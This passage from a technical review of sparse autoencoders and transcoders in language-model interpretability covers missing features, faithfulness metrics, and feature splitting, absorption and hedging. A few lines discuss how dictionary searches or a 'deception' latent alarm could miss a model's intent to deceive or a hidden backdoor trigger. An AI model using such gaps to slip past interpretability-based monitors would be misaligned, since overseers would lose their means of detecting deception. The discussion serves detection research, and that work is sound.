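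They then built a supervised dictionary, with one vector for each value $v$ of each attribute:

$$u_v = \mathbb{E}[x \mid v] - \mathbb{E}[x].$$

The vector for each value is the average activation for prompts with that value, minus the overall average. Adding three such vectors to the overall average approximates an activation well. To test whether the network uses these vectors, the researchers replaced one name's vector with another's. The model's prediction matched the one it makes when given the activation from a prompt containing the other name more than 80% of the time. So these features are directions that the network uses, which the borough test did not establish for its concepts.

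To compare against that reference, the researchers trained sparse autoencoders on the same parts of the network. At one attention head that uses both names, they found latents for many individual names in Mary's role but few in John's. This held across a wide range of widths and sparsity penalties. Rarity can't explain the difference, because every prompt has one name in each role. Importance can't explain it either, because removing either name's information changed the model's output by about the same amount.

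But the vectors for Mary's role were slightly longer. As the researchers shrank them, the autoencoders found steadily more latents for John's role. Makelov and colleagues call this occlusion. A feature can be common and important to the network and still have no latent, because a slightly stronger feature tends to occur with it.

Autoencoders trained on general web text did worse than those trained on the task's own prompts. Noticeably changing one attribute often required editing 32 or more latents, even though an algorithm could pick whichever latents worked best, while the supervised dictionary required swapping only one vector. The web-text autoencoders did about as well as task-trained ones whose decoder directions had stayed at their random starting values. All the autoencoders used the original L1 design without exhaustive tuning, so later designs might do better. The experiment also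 covers only one task in one small model.

### Missing features in the error

A list cannot reveal a feature that nobody thought to put on it. The reconstruction error may contain traces of such features, and Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, tried to separate them from other kinds of error. Suppose the dictionary has learned the $m$ most common features, with approximate strengths $\hat a_i$ and directions $\hat v_i$. The error is then

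$$x-\hat{x} \;=\; \underbrace{\sum_{i>m} a_i v_i}_{\text{missing features}} \;+\; \underbrace{\sum_{i\le m}\big(a_i v_i-\hat a_i \hat v_i\big)}_{\text{mistakes on learned features}} \;+\; \underbrace{\text{Dense}(x)}_{\text{no sparse description}} .$$

The researchers fitted the best linear map from the activation $x$ to the error. If a missing feature's direction $v_i$ is perpendicular to all the others, its contribution is $(v_i \cdot x)\,v_i$, which is linear in $x$. The mistakes on learned features depend on which latents cross their thresholds, so a linear map should predict them poorly. By this reasoning, the part of the error that the map predicts contains mostly missing features and dense structure.

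The linear map predicted between 15% and 72% of the error's variance for Gemma Scope's autoencoders on the 2-billion- and 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 models. The share fell as width increased, as one would expect if wider autoencoders capture some of the missing features. But in the middle layers, the part that neither the autoencoder nor the linear map could explain stayed about the same as width increased at a given L0. It shrank somewhat in other layers, where fewer autoencoders were available to test. Large autoencoders also did badly on mostly the same tokens as small ones.

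It would be natural to read the predictable part as missing features and the constant part as something else, but superposition weakens that reading. Suppose the error consists of nothing but missing features, which account for a fraction $c$ of the variance in activations, and suppose that all features point evenly in every direction. The best linear guess at the missing part is then just $c\,x$, and it predicts only a fraction $c$ of the error. The share of the total variance left over is

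$$c(1-c).$$

With $c = 0.2$, 80% of the error would look nonlinear even though all of it came from missing linear features. Engels and colleagues saw this pattern in a simulation with random directions and no noise, where the unexplained share followed a parabola as they removed features from the dictionary.

The method worked much better when the researchers treated the directions of a trained dictionary as the true features. Its estimates then correlated at 0.98 with the dense noise added to the activations, and at 0.90 with the noise added to the reconstructions. So the split is credible if the missing features are arranged like the ones already found. Nobody can check that, and features that autoencoders fail to find may well be arranged differently.

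Other tests give modest support for a real difference between the two parts. The researchers trained a new autoencoder on each part. The autoencoder for the linear part left 54% of the variance unexplained, compared with 59% for the nonlinear part, and its latents were about five percentage points more interpretable. Replacing the encoder with a stronger search method cut the total error by 3–5% but hardly changed the nonlinear part. This result counts somewhat against the idea that the nonlinear part consists of encoder mistakes, though it could still come from learned directions that are slightly wrong.

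Changing the training data gives more direct evidence about the linear part of the error. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) compared Gemma Scope's general autoencoders for Gemma 2 9B with ones trained on clinical text. The specialised autoencoders left a smaller error, and a linear map could predict a smaller share of that error. Both results would be expected if the linear part contains features that a general dictionary had no room for.

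### How far extra width helps

Gao and colleagues measured how reconstruction improves with size in autoencoders for GPT-4. For a dictionary of $n$ latents with $k$ active, they fitted the unexplained share of the variance as

$$L(n,k) = e^{-0.50\,+\,0.26\ln k\,-\,0.017\ln n\,-\,0.042\ln k \ln n} \;+\; e^{-1.32\,-\,0.085\ln k}.$$

The first term shrinks as the dictionary grows, but the second does not depend on $n$ at all. The formula gives these values.

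| Active latents | 1 million latents | 16 million | 1 billion (extrapolated) | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 36% | 30% | 25% | 20% |
| 128 | 28% | 23% | 20% | 18% |

With 128 active latents, making the autoencoder a thousand times wider reduced the unexplained share only from 28% to 20%. Larger language models also required wider autoencoders to reach the same error.

The floor may have causes other than missing features. If a token has more active features than the $k$ latents the autoencoder may use, even a complete dictionary leaves an error. But the floor falls only slightly when $k$ quadruples, which hints that this limit isn't the main cause. Gao and colleagues suggest unstructured noise in the activations as a cause. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* treats the floor's origin as unresolved, and adds that curved features alone would not produce a permanent floor,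 since more latents can approximate a curve more closely.

Curved features could still slow progress by using up latents. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) models how an autoencoder divides its latents between curved features and others. For a circle covered by $n$ latents, one active at a time, the average unexplained share is about $\pi^2/(3n^2)$, so the next latent reduces it by about $6.6/n^3$. If the circle is active on 1% of tokens, it can take up about 87 latents before the next one is better used on a separate feature of equal strength that occurs once in ten million tokens. That is a small loss for a dictionary with millions of latents. Shapes with more dimensions could take up far more, because their error falls more slowly as latents are added.

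Autoencoders can also explain nearly all the variance in a model's activations and still leave large gaps in the part that carries most of the content. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes models in which a single direction accounts for nearly all the variance. In Qwen-2.5-7B, autoencoders explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside that direction unexplained. Across the models tested, this unexplained share was 12–33% with 64 active latents.

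### When a search finds no latent

These gaps matter when someone searches a dictionary for a dangerous property, such as an intention to deceive, and finds nothing. Suppose the searcher initially thinks there is a 50% chance that the network represents the property. If the dictionary has a latent for 60% of the properties that the network represents, as with the boroughs, and never produces a false match, an empty search lowers that probability only to 29%. If it has a latent for just 10%, the probability is still 47%.

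The lower figure may be closer to the truth for some of the most important properties. A hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave might appear in almost no ordinary text, so by the frequency rule only an enormous dictionary would capture it. A dictionary could also miss a more common property because it is occluded by a stronger one, spread over several latents, or represented at another layer.

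Researchers looking for a property can improve their chances of finding it by training the autoencoder on text where it is likely to occur. Lamsiyah and colleagues list poor coverage in the training data as a separate source of failure, one that changing the design will not fix. If labelled examples exist, a probe is a stronger check. In the chess model, probes scored 0.98, while the best single latents averaged 0.48. But a probe can only test for a property that someone has already thought of, and sparse autoencoders appealed to safety researchers partly because they might reveal properties no one had thought of.

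## Faithfulness to activations, behaviour and computation

Recovering a feature takes more than finding a latent for a concept, because the latent may misrepresent how the network handles that concept. Researchers call an autoencoder faithful on any of three grounds: its reconstructions are close to the activations, the model behaves the same when the reconstructions replace the activations, or its latents are the variables that the model computes with.

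A made-up layer shows how far these can come apart. Its activation has three coordinates, $(u, s, t)$. The next layer ignores $u$ and answers "yes" if $s + t$ is positive. On every normal input, $u$ is 10 or −10, $s$ is 0.1 or −0.1, and $t$ is 0. Here are three reconstructions of the activation $(10,\ 0.1,\ 0)$:

| Reconstruction | Squared error, as a share of squared length | Answer | Coordinate that carries the answer |
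|---|---|---|---|
| (10, −0.1, 0) | 0.04% | wrong | $s$ |
| (0, 0.1, 0) | 99.99% | right | $s$ |
| (10, 0, 0.1) | 0.02% | right | $t$ |

The reconstruction (10, −0.1, 0) is faithful to the activation but not to behaviour. The reconstruction (10, 0, 0.1) is close to the activation and preserves behaviour exactly, but anyone reading the latents would conclude that the network stores its answer in $t$, which it never uses. The reconstruction (0, 0.1, 0) loses almost all of the activation but still preserves behaviour, so preserving behaviour doesn't require an accurate reconstruction.

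Some language models do have a dominant coordinate like $u$, a single direction that accounts for nearly all the variance. Autoencoders can also reconstruct the activations of untrained networks well. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* reports that in many settings autoencoders get similar reconstruction scores on trained Pythia models and on ones with random weights.

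### Loss recovered and KL divergence

To test behaviour, researchers put the reconstruction in place of the activation at one layer, let the remaining layers run, and compare the model's predictions with the original ones. The usual yardstick is the model's loss, the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Loss recovered places the result on a scale between the intact model and a model with that layer's activation set to zero:

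$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{reconstruction}}}{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{clean}}} .$$

Suppose the clean loss is 3.0, the loss with the reconstruction is 3.1, and the loss with the layer zeroed is 10.0. Then the autoencoder recovers $6.9/7.0$, or 98.6%, of the loss.

The comparison behind this near-perfect score is very lenient, because zeroing the residual stream erases everything the model has computed so far. A loss of 10.0 is equivalent to guessing evenly among about 22,000 tokens. An autoencoder that raised the loss from 3.0 to 3.7 would still score 90%, even though it would typically halve the probability of the correct token.

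Gao and colleagues prefer to express the rise in loss in terms of training compute. Their 16-million-latent autoencoder for GPT-4 recovered 98.2% of the loss, but when its reconstructions replaced the original activations, GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute.

Both figures can be true because loss falls very slowly as compute grows. As an illustration, let $L = 1.7 + a\,C^{-0.15}$ for compute $C$, which is roughly the shape that scaling studies have found. A rise from 3.0 to 3.1 lifts the reducible part from 1.3 to 1.4, and that is equivalent to dividing the compute by

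$$\left(\frac{1.4}{1.3}\right)^{1/0.15} \approx 1.6 .$$

For a stronger model with a clean loss of 2.0, the same rise of 0.1 is equivalent to dividing it by about 6.8. A given rise in loss therefore matters more in a stronger model, but loss recovered does not reflect this difference.

Loss also ignores what happens to the other tokens. Say the model gives "Paris" 50%, "Lyon" 40% and "Nice" 10%, and with the reconstruction it gives them 50%, 10% and 40%. If the next word is "Paris", the loss hasn't changed at all. KL divergence compares the whole distributions, $P$ from the original model and $Q$ from the altered one:

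$$D_{\text{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_{t} P(t)\,\ln\frac{P(t)}{Q(t)} .$$

It is zero only if the two agree on every token. Here it comes to $0.3 \ln 4 \approx 0.42$.

The research log *Your SAE looks solved. Your model disagrees* (2026) argues that such measures should be the main acceptance test. It reports that, at middle layers and fixed sparsity, explained variance can look inflated in larger models while the autoencoder preserves behaviour less well.

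### Why reconstruction errors do more harm than random ones

Squared error counts every direction equally, but a network responds more to changes in some directions than in others. In March 2024 Wes Gurnee tested how much this matters in GPT-2 small. For about 2 million tokens, Gurnee replaced residual-stream activations with their reconstructions or with random points at the same distance from the originals. The KL divergence from the original predictions was 2.2 to 4.5 times as large with the reconstructions as with the random points, depending on the layer. For autoencoders on attention outputs, the ratio was 0.9 to 1.7.

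Errors compounding across tokens did not explain the ratio, which stayed above 2 when Gurnee replaced the activation of a single token. The shrinkage caused by an L1 penalty did not explain it either. Gurnee called the errors pathological and took them as a sign that reducing squared error further might not make autoencoders more faithful.

Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, attribute much of the puzzle to the choice of random error. Real activations vary a lot in some directions and hardly at all in others, whereas Gurnee's random errors were spread evenly over all directions. Lee and Heimersheim instead generated pairs of random vectors with the same mean and covariance as real activations, and used the difference between the two vectors as the direction of the error. They also tried the difference between two real activations from elsewhere in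 the data. They did not use the original activation in the subtraction, because removing part of it turned out to be unusually disruptive.

The reconstructions no longer looked pathological when compared with these more realistic errors. At layer 6, the KL divergences were nearly the same. The results at other layers varied considerably, and Lee and Heimersheim do not explain why.

I would expect something like this if autoencoder errors lie mostly in directions the network cares about.

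If only 100 of GPT-2's 768 dimensions affected the later layers, an evenly spread error would have 13% of its squared length in those 100. An error with 40% there would do about three times the damage, assuming that damage grows with squared length. Autoencoder errors are probably concentrated in this way, since they consist partly of features that the dictionary left out, and Engels and colleagues could predict about half of the error from the activation. The error does harm on either account, and the new baseline explains why squared error understates that harm.

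### Training on the model's predictions

If behaviour is what matters, one can train for it directly. Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, argue that squared error makes an autoencoder spend latents on whatever is large in the activations, as $u$ is in the made-up layer, even if it hardly affects the output. Their end-to-end autoencoders drop the reconstruction term:

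$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{e2e}} = \text{KL}(\hat{y}, y) + \phi\,\|f(x)\|_1 ,$$

where $y$ is the model's original prediction, $\hat{y}$ is its prediction with the autoencoder's output in place, and $\phi$ sets the strength of the sparsity penalty. The model's own weights stay frozen. A variant adds the squared error at all later layers, so that the rest of the network has to pass through roughly its usual states.

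Braun and colleagues compared three autoencoders at layer 6 of GPT-2 small that did similar damage to the model's loss:

| Training | Active latents per token | Latents that ever fire | Rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.14 |
| End-to-end | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.14 |
| End-to-end with later layers | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.12 |

Automated interpretability scores were no worse for the variant whose loss included later layers than for ordinary autoencoders, but training took 2 to 3.5 times as long. A more serious problem was that the plain end-to-end version had much larger errors than the ordinary autoencoder at every later layer, which suggests that it reached the same predictions through a different computation. In the made-up layer, for example, an end-to-end autoencoder could just as well put the answer in $t$. Plain end-to-end training also produced quite different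 latents from different random starts. Adding the later layers to the loss largely fixed both the large errors and the inconsistent latents.

End-to-end training optimises the same quantity that serves as the test, which is an obvious concern. Braun and colleagues reply that an explanation should account for as much of the network's performance as possible, so it makes sense to optimise for that. This is a fair defence of end-to-end training as a way to get faithful behaviour, but it doesn't show that the latents are closer to the network's own variables. Lee and Heimersheim found no sign that they are. When they pushed activations along latents' directions, plain end-to-end latents changed the output less than ordinary ones at a similar L0. Lee and Heimersheim suspect that end-to-end directions are spread more evenly through the space, and they caution that comparing at equal L0 may not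 be fair.

Most of the gain from end-to-end training can be had with little extra compute. *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* (Karvonen, 2025) trained autoencoders in the ordinary way, then switched to an equal mix of squared error and KL divergence for the last 25 million tokens. This cut the rise in loss by 20–50%, and on Gemma-2-2B it matched or beat full end-to-end training at three of four sparsity levels. Results on benchmarks, including some that edit latents, were mixed.

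Karvonen's experiments also suggest that part of the excess harm has a simple common source. Several different corrections gave similar gains, and combining them added little. Even a rank-2 adjustment to the autoencoder, which can change its output along only two directions, captured more than half of the benefit, and such an adjustment can't supply thousands of missing features. However, at least half of the rise in loss remained after the correction.

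### Transcoders and the route to an output

An autoencoder describes what an activation contains. To explain how the network turns one activation into the next, researchers have to trace effects through the MLP, where one latent may affect a later one through a huge number of neurons. They can measure the effect on one input, but it may be different on the next. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of a latent for Polish surnames that helps to activate a later latent. Measuring this effect on one text doesn't show whether English surnames would also help to activate the later latent.

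A transcoder has the same form as a sparse autoencoder, but it reads the MLP's input $x$ and learns to predict the MLP's output:

$$\mathcal{L} = \|\text{MLP}(x) - \text{TC}(x)\|_2^2 + \lambda\,\|f(x)\|_1 .$$

Once transcoders stand in for the MLPs, the direct contribution of an earlier latent $i$ to a later latent $j$ on the same token is

$$f_i(x)\,(d_i \cdot e_j),$$

where $d_i$ is the decoder direction of latent $i$ and $e_j$ is the encoder row of latent $j$. Only $f_i(x)$ depends on the input. The dot product is fixed by the weights, so it describes a connection that holds for every text. On models of up to 1.4 billion parameters, transcoders did about as well as autoencoders or better in the trade-off between sparsity and loss. In a blind comparison, Dunefsky and colleagues found a pattern in 41 of 50 transcoder latents and 38 of 50 autoencoder latents.

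Faithfulness became more important when researchers moved from describing activations to imitating computation. Many didn't notice how much more, and Olah (2025) admits in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* that this was true of Anthropic's own work. Latents that describe an activation can be useful even if the network doesn't compute with them, but a transcoder that reaches the right output by the wrong steps gives a false explanation of how the network computes it.

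Olah's example is a layer that computes absolute values, $y_i = \text{ReLU}(x_i) + \text{ReLU}(-x_i)$, separately for each coordinate. A transcoder learns this correctly from random data. Olah then made one point, $p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, \dots)$, appear again and again, in about 5% of the data. The transcoder now grew a latent that recognised $p$ and output $p$, because one active latent is cheaper than three. A simple version of such a latent contributes

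$$p \cdot \text{ReLU}(p \cdot x - 2),$$

which gives exactly the right answer at $p$. But raise the first coordinate from 1 to 1.1, and the latent raises all three outputs to 1.1, whereas the real layer raises only the first. The network has no special knowledge of $p$. The transcoder memorised it.

Comparing derivatives reveals the difference, so Olah added a penalty for any mismatch between the transcoder's Jacobian and the layer's. The memorising latent disappeared, though some others remained slightly distorted. Olah describes the work as very preliminary and expects superposition in a network to blur the Jacobian, so that an exact match wouldn't be desirable.

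Ordinary transcoders have to match the real network after every layer, which limits how much their computation can differ from the network's. Cross-layer transcoders loosen this constraint, because each latent reads from one layer and can write to the outputs of all later MLPs. This keeps the explanation short when several layers build up the same feature. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* tests them on a two-layer network that computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where XOR means that exactly one of two inputs is true. The network computes the XORs in one layer and combines them in the next. According to the online write-up of the experiment, the transcoder reproduced every output perfectly without using any latents in the later layer. Eight latents in the earlier layer formed a lookup table and wrote the final answer directly. The sparsity penalty encourages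 this, because a latent that is already active can write to further layers with almost no increase in the penalty.

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) replaced every MLP of an 18-layer transformer language model with a cross-layer transcoder. The largest version chose the same next token as the original model on 50% of test prompts, excluding easy ones. To study a particular prompt, they added the error back at each layer and froze the attention patterns, so that the output matched the original exactly. They noted that this doesn't guarantee a matching mechanism, so they altered latents and checked whether other latents and the output responded as the explanation predicted. The responses generally agreed qualitatively with the predictions, with some deviations.

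### Ablating and steering a latent

The same approach works for individual latents in an autoencoder. Ablation removes what a latent contributes, and steering adds some amount $c$ of its direction:

$$x_{\text{ablated}} = x - f_i(x)\,d_i, \qquad x_{\text{steered}} = x + c\,d_i .$$

Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, used these tests to check whether a latent with a good cosine match to a feature also has the causal role expected of it. Bal used a toy network with 32 features in 8 dimensions, each absent 95% of the time. The network kept the 22 most important features and dropped the other 10. Bal trained TopK autoencoders with 128 latents on its activations, a good one with $k = 4$ and a deliberately poor one with $k = 13$. Both values of $k$ exceed the average number of active features per input, which is below two. A feature counted as recovered if some latent's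 direction had a cosine of at least 0.90 with it, ignoring the sign. Bal then presented each feature alone 500 times and called the matching latent causally inert if it never fired.

Bal states in the abstract that up to 77% of the features that passed the cosine test in the poor autoencoder were inert. But in the body of the paper, the 77% refers to 17 inert features among all 22 best matches, whether or not they reached the test's threshold of 0.90, and Bal identifies only one of the 17 as having passed. In a later rerun, 18 features passed in the poor autoencoder, and 3 of those (17%) were inert. In the good autoencoder, all 22 passed and 2 were inert.

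All five inert matches in the rerun had the same cause. The toy network had stored some features in pairs with opposite directions, and the autoencoder had learned one latent for each pair. Since the test ignored the sign of the cosine, that latent matched both features almost perfectly, but it could fire for only one of them. A signed cosine test would have rejected these matches. The study is therefore better evidence against unsigned cosines than against geometric tests in general.

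It is also very small, and the rerun trained each autoencoder only once. Bal's check on a published GPT-2 autoencoder provides no stronger evidence. Of 83 concepts, 7 passed a threshold lowered to 0.5, and 1 of those 7 was inert.

### Does an effect show that the model uses the feature?

Bal's inert latents never fire for the feature in question, but steering them is very effective. When Bal forced one of them to a negative value, which the autoencoder can never produce by itself, the target feature's output moved 310 times as much as the other features' outputs did on average. Ablating the same latent had no effect on the target feature.

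So changing a latent can change the output even if the model doesn't use that feature. In the made-up layer, adding 0.2 to $t$ turns a "no" into a "yes", although the network never stores anything in $t$. Steering shows that later layers can respond to a direction, but not that the network ever sends information along it.

A latent's effect on the output also needs a baseline. Lee and Heimersheim found that pushing activations along latents' directions changed GPT-2's output more than pushing them in uniformly random directions. Compared with more realistic random directions, latents from some autoencoders had larger effects, but latents from others had smaller ones. Changing a latent can also disturb much besides its target. *Size Doesn't Matter* (2026) ablated groups of latents that probes had linked to a class, and separated the intended change in the output from the side effects. It traced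 diffuse side effects to latents that respond to the overall length of the activation.

The most serious objection is that interventions put the network into states it would never reach by itself, so its responses may reveal little about normal operation. Researchers can answer much of this objection by using values that occur naturally. They can ablate a latent only where it fires, or give it the value it has on another real input, as Makelov and colleagues did with names. They can also predict beforehand what should change and what should stay the same. This procedure gives the right result in the made-up layer, where swapping $s$ between two inputs can flip the answer, while swapping $t$ does nothing because $t$ is always 0.

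If two features always occur together, we can't tell from natural inputs whether the network uses one, the other or their sum. If ablating a latent has no effect, the network may still use it, because a second latent may carry the same information and make up for the loss.

Some researchers would accept an explanation that predicts a model's behaviour correctly, even if the model uses a different procedure. In the discussion of the cross-layer transcoder experiment, one commenter argued that faithfulness is about how well an explanation holds up on new kinds of input. The reply was that repeated addition and the multiplication taught in school agree on every pair of numbers but are still different procedures. The commenter didn't dispute defining faithfulness by procedure, but cared about unfaithful explanations only if they led to wrong predictions on new kinds of input. A difference in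 procedure may not matter for steering a model, but it does matter to someone who wants to know whether the model worked out an answer or recalled it.

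## Features that are split, absorbed or mixed

Researchers often decide what a latent represents by reading the passages on which it fires most strongly. This can reveal that a latent fires on the wrong inputs, but not that it fails to fire on some inputs where its feature is present. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) gives the example of a latent that seems to track cities in the United States but never fires on New York or Detroit, a gap that a list of its strongest passages would not show.

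Features tend to be split or absorbed when they form a hierarchy, as "American city" and "New York" do. In splitting, several specific latents replace the general one. For example, latents for commas, periods and question marks may replace a latent for punctuation marks. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that the general category may be the one that matters to the network's behaviour. In absorption, the general latent remains but fails to activate where a specific latent has replaced it. In hedging, the dictionary is too narrow to give two correlated features a latent each, so one latent mixes them.

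### Why the loss rewards a gap

Suppose a parent feature is present on 30% of tokens and a child feature on 10%, and the child appears only when the parent does. Both have strength 1 when present, and their directions $v_p$ and $v_c$ are perpendicular unit vectors. An autoencoder with a separate latent for each feature reconstructs them perfectly, with an average L1 penalty of $0.3 + 0.1 = 0.40$.

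Now let the parent latent fall silent whenever the child is present, and point the second latent along both features at once. Its decoder column must have length 1, so it is $(v_p + v_c)/\sqrt2$, and the latent needs a value of $\sqrt2$ to reproduce $v_p + v_c$. Reconstruction is still perfect, but the average penalty is lower:

$$0.2 \times 1 + 0.1 \times \sqrt2 \approx 0.34 .$$

Any positive weight on the penalty therefore favours the dictionary with the gap. Penalising the number of active latents instead would have the same effect, because the gap also lowers that number, from 0.40 to 0.30 per token.

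The parent latent now fires on only two thirds of the tokens that contain its feature. Its precision is still perfect and its decoder column is still $v_p$, so the parent would count as fully recovered under a score based on cosine similarity. The other latent fires on exactly the tokens that contain the child feature, but its cosine similarity with the child's direction is only 0.71.

A small change to the encoder produces this gap. If the parent latent's encoder row is $v_p - v_c$, the latent outputs 1 when the parent is present alone and 0 when both features are present. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) prove in *A is for Absorption* that even a partial change lowers the penalty. They use an encoder row $v_p - \delta v_c$ and a second decoder column $v_c + \delta v_p$, and let $\delta$ rise from 0 to 1. They allow the second column to grow longer than 1, which would bring the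 penalty in this example down to 0.30. With columns held at length 1, the penalty on a token with both features is $1 - \delta + \sqrt{1+\delta^2}$, which also falls steadily, from 2 to $\sqrt2$. Training can therefore move gradually into absorption without passing through a worse solution.

Their toy experiments support this. An autoencoder recovered four features perfectly when they fired independently, but developed the gap when one feature fired only together with another. Absorption also occurred in a BatchTopK autoencoder, which has no L1 penalty. When the parent feature's strength varied, absorption was partial. The parent latent fired weakly alongside the child to correct the total, and did not fire when the parent feature was weak. Absorption also occurred without a strict hierarchy. When the child feature appeared without its parent 5% of the time, the parent latent's value was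 0.67 alongside the child and 1.00 elsewhere.

Splitting follows from the same arithmetic. Suppose the parent has three children instead of one, and every token with the parent has exactly one of them. The sparsity penalty is then 0.60 with separate latents but 0.42 with three latents that each combine the parent with one child, so a separate parent latent is no longer needed.

A strong penalty can also erase the children. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, use "absorption" for this outcome, in which parent and children collapse into one shared direction. If $k$ children are active at once and each adds a component of size $\alpha$, separate latents incur a count penalty of $k\lambda$, while one shared latent incurs $\lambda$ and leaves an error of $k\alpha^2$. The shared latent is cheaper when

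$$\lambda > \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k-1} .$$

This formula predicted the switch to within 15% in all 30 synthetic settings they tested.

Activations alone can't show that a gap is an error. A network with the parent and child described above produces the same activations as one with two features, $v_p$ and $v_p + v_c$, that never occur together. For the second network, the dictionary with the "gap" would be correct. Telling the two networks apart requires other evidence, such as whether later layers use the parent's direction on tokens where the parent latent is inactive.

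### The word "short" starts with S

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues looked for such evidence in a task where the right answer is known for every word. They gave Gemma-2-2B prompts with several examples of words and their first letters, followed by a new word whose first letter the model had to supply. They trained a probe for each letter on the activations at the new word. They then searched the Gemma Scope dictionaries with about 16,000 and 65,000 latents for the latent whose encoder direction was closest to each probe.

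None of these latents classified first letters as well as the probes did. They had high precision and low recall in very sparse autoencoders, and low precision and high recall in dense ones.

One latent at layer 3 seemed to represent "starts with S", with an F1 score of 0.81, but it did not fire on the word "short". A latent for the word "short" fired instead. Its direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the "S" probe, about a fifth of the first latent's, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount along the probe's direction. Ablating the "short" latent sharply reduced the model's preference for the correct letter, but had no significant effect once the researchers had removed the probe's direction from it. So the later layers used the "starts with S" direction on "short" even though the first latent did not fire.

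To measure how common this is, Chanin and colleagues first had to separate absorption from harmless splitting. Some dictionaries have one latent for words that start with a capital "L" and another for lowercase "l", which together do the job well. The researchers therefore trained probes on one latent, then on two, and so on. They treated an additional latent as part of a split if it raised the F1 score by more than 0.03. A token counted as absorbed if it passed all of these tests:

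- The probe on the full activation identified the letter correctly, but none of the letter's main latents fired.
- The latent whose ablation did most harm to the correct answer had a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe.
- That latent's effect exceeded the next largest by at least 1.0, measured as the correct letter's lead over the average wrong letter in the model's raw output scores.

The absorption rate is the number of absorbed tokens divided by the number that the probe correctly assigns to the letter. It rose with dictionary width and sparsity, varied widely between letters and showed no clear trend across layers. Every autoencoder they tested on a language model had some absorption, including ones they trained on Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen2 0.5B. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) later used a similar measure in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*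 and found a rate of 0.49 for a BatchTopK autoencoder with 65,536 latents and an L0 of 40.

A wider dictionary has room for rarer features, but each new specific latent can also take over inputs that a general latent should fire on. Widening a dictionary to capture more features can therefore make its general latents worse detectors. For example, an alarm based on a "deception" latent could miss the kinds of deception that have their own latents.

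The original measure probably underestimates absorption. It misses cases where several latents together represent the parent feature or where the main latent fires only weakly. It also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B, because by then attention has copied the letter to the position where the model answers, and ablations at the word have little effect. A variant works at any layer because it replaces ablation with a measure of how much each latent contributes along the probe's direction, but it does not show that the model uses the absorbed direction. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses such a variant, in which one other latent must supply at least 40% of the activation's component along the probe, and extends the test from letters to families of concepts.

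### One latent for two features

A narrower dictionary has less room for specific latents that could absorb a general one, but it can mix features in a single latent instead. If the same parent and child have only one latent between them and it points along $v_p$, it misses the child completely, and the average squared error is 0.10. Tilting it 22.5 degrees towards the child lowers the error to 0.059, the minimum for any single direction without biases. The tilted latent still fires on exactly the tokens that contain the parent, but its cosine similarity with the parent falls to 0.92, and it adds some of the child to the reconstruction whenever the parent occurs alone.

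Chanin and colleagues showed this effect, called hedging, by training a one-latent autoencoder on a parent and child feature, with the child present in a fifth of the parent's occurrences. The latent's cosine similarity with the child was about a quarter of its similarity with the parent, close to the 0.24 that the calculation above gives for those frequencies.

Hedging can also occur between features that aren't in a hierarchy. When two features tended not to occur together, the latent for one included a negative component of the other. When the features were independent, the latent was correct, but the decoder bias absorbed the feature without a latent at its average strength. A stronger L1 penalty removed the mixing for some positively correlated features, but not for hierarchical or negatively correlated ones. The mixing was caused by having too few latents, since an autoencoder with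 one latent per feature learned correlated pairs correctly.

For a parent and its children, the failures differ as follows.

| | Splitting | Absorption | Hedging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent latent's firing | no such latent | silent beside some children | correct |
| Parent latent's direction | no such latent | correct | tilted towards the children |
| Main cause | sparsity | sparsity | reconstruction error |
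| Grows worse in | wider dictionaries | wider dictionaries | narrower dictionaries |

To look for hedging in language models, the researchers added 64 latents to a trained autoencoder and continued training both the extended and the original version on the same text. If an old latent's decoder column had included a component for a feature that now had its own latent, the column should lose that component. They measured how far the old columns moved within the space spanned by the new ones, and subtracted the movement expected for random directions. Absorption should not affect this measure, because it changes the parent latent's encoder but not its decoder column.

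Every autoencoder tested on Gemma-2-2B, at widths from 128 to 65,536 latents, showed some hedging, and those with 4,096 latents or fewer showed much more. In one example, a newly added latent learned to fire on stylesheets in web pages. The old latent that lost most of that direction tracked "rel", an HTML attribute used to link stylesheets and other files. The measure of hedging depends on how many latents are added, so it is better for comparing widths than for estimating how wrong a typical latent's direction is.

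### Too few active latents

An autoencoder with enough latents to represent every feature can still mix features if too few latents may fire at once. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) trained autoencoders with 50 latents on data with 50 perpendicular features, an average of 11 of which were active per input. With an L0 of 11, the autoencoder learned every feature. With an L0 of 18, some latents mixed features, though many were still correct. With an L0 of 5, every latent was wrong.

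At the low setting, the wrong dictionary had the lower loss. The trained autoencoder had a mean squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for one built from the true directions and held to the same L0. The usual plot of sparsity against reconstruction would therefore rank the correct dictionary below the trained one.

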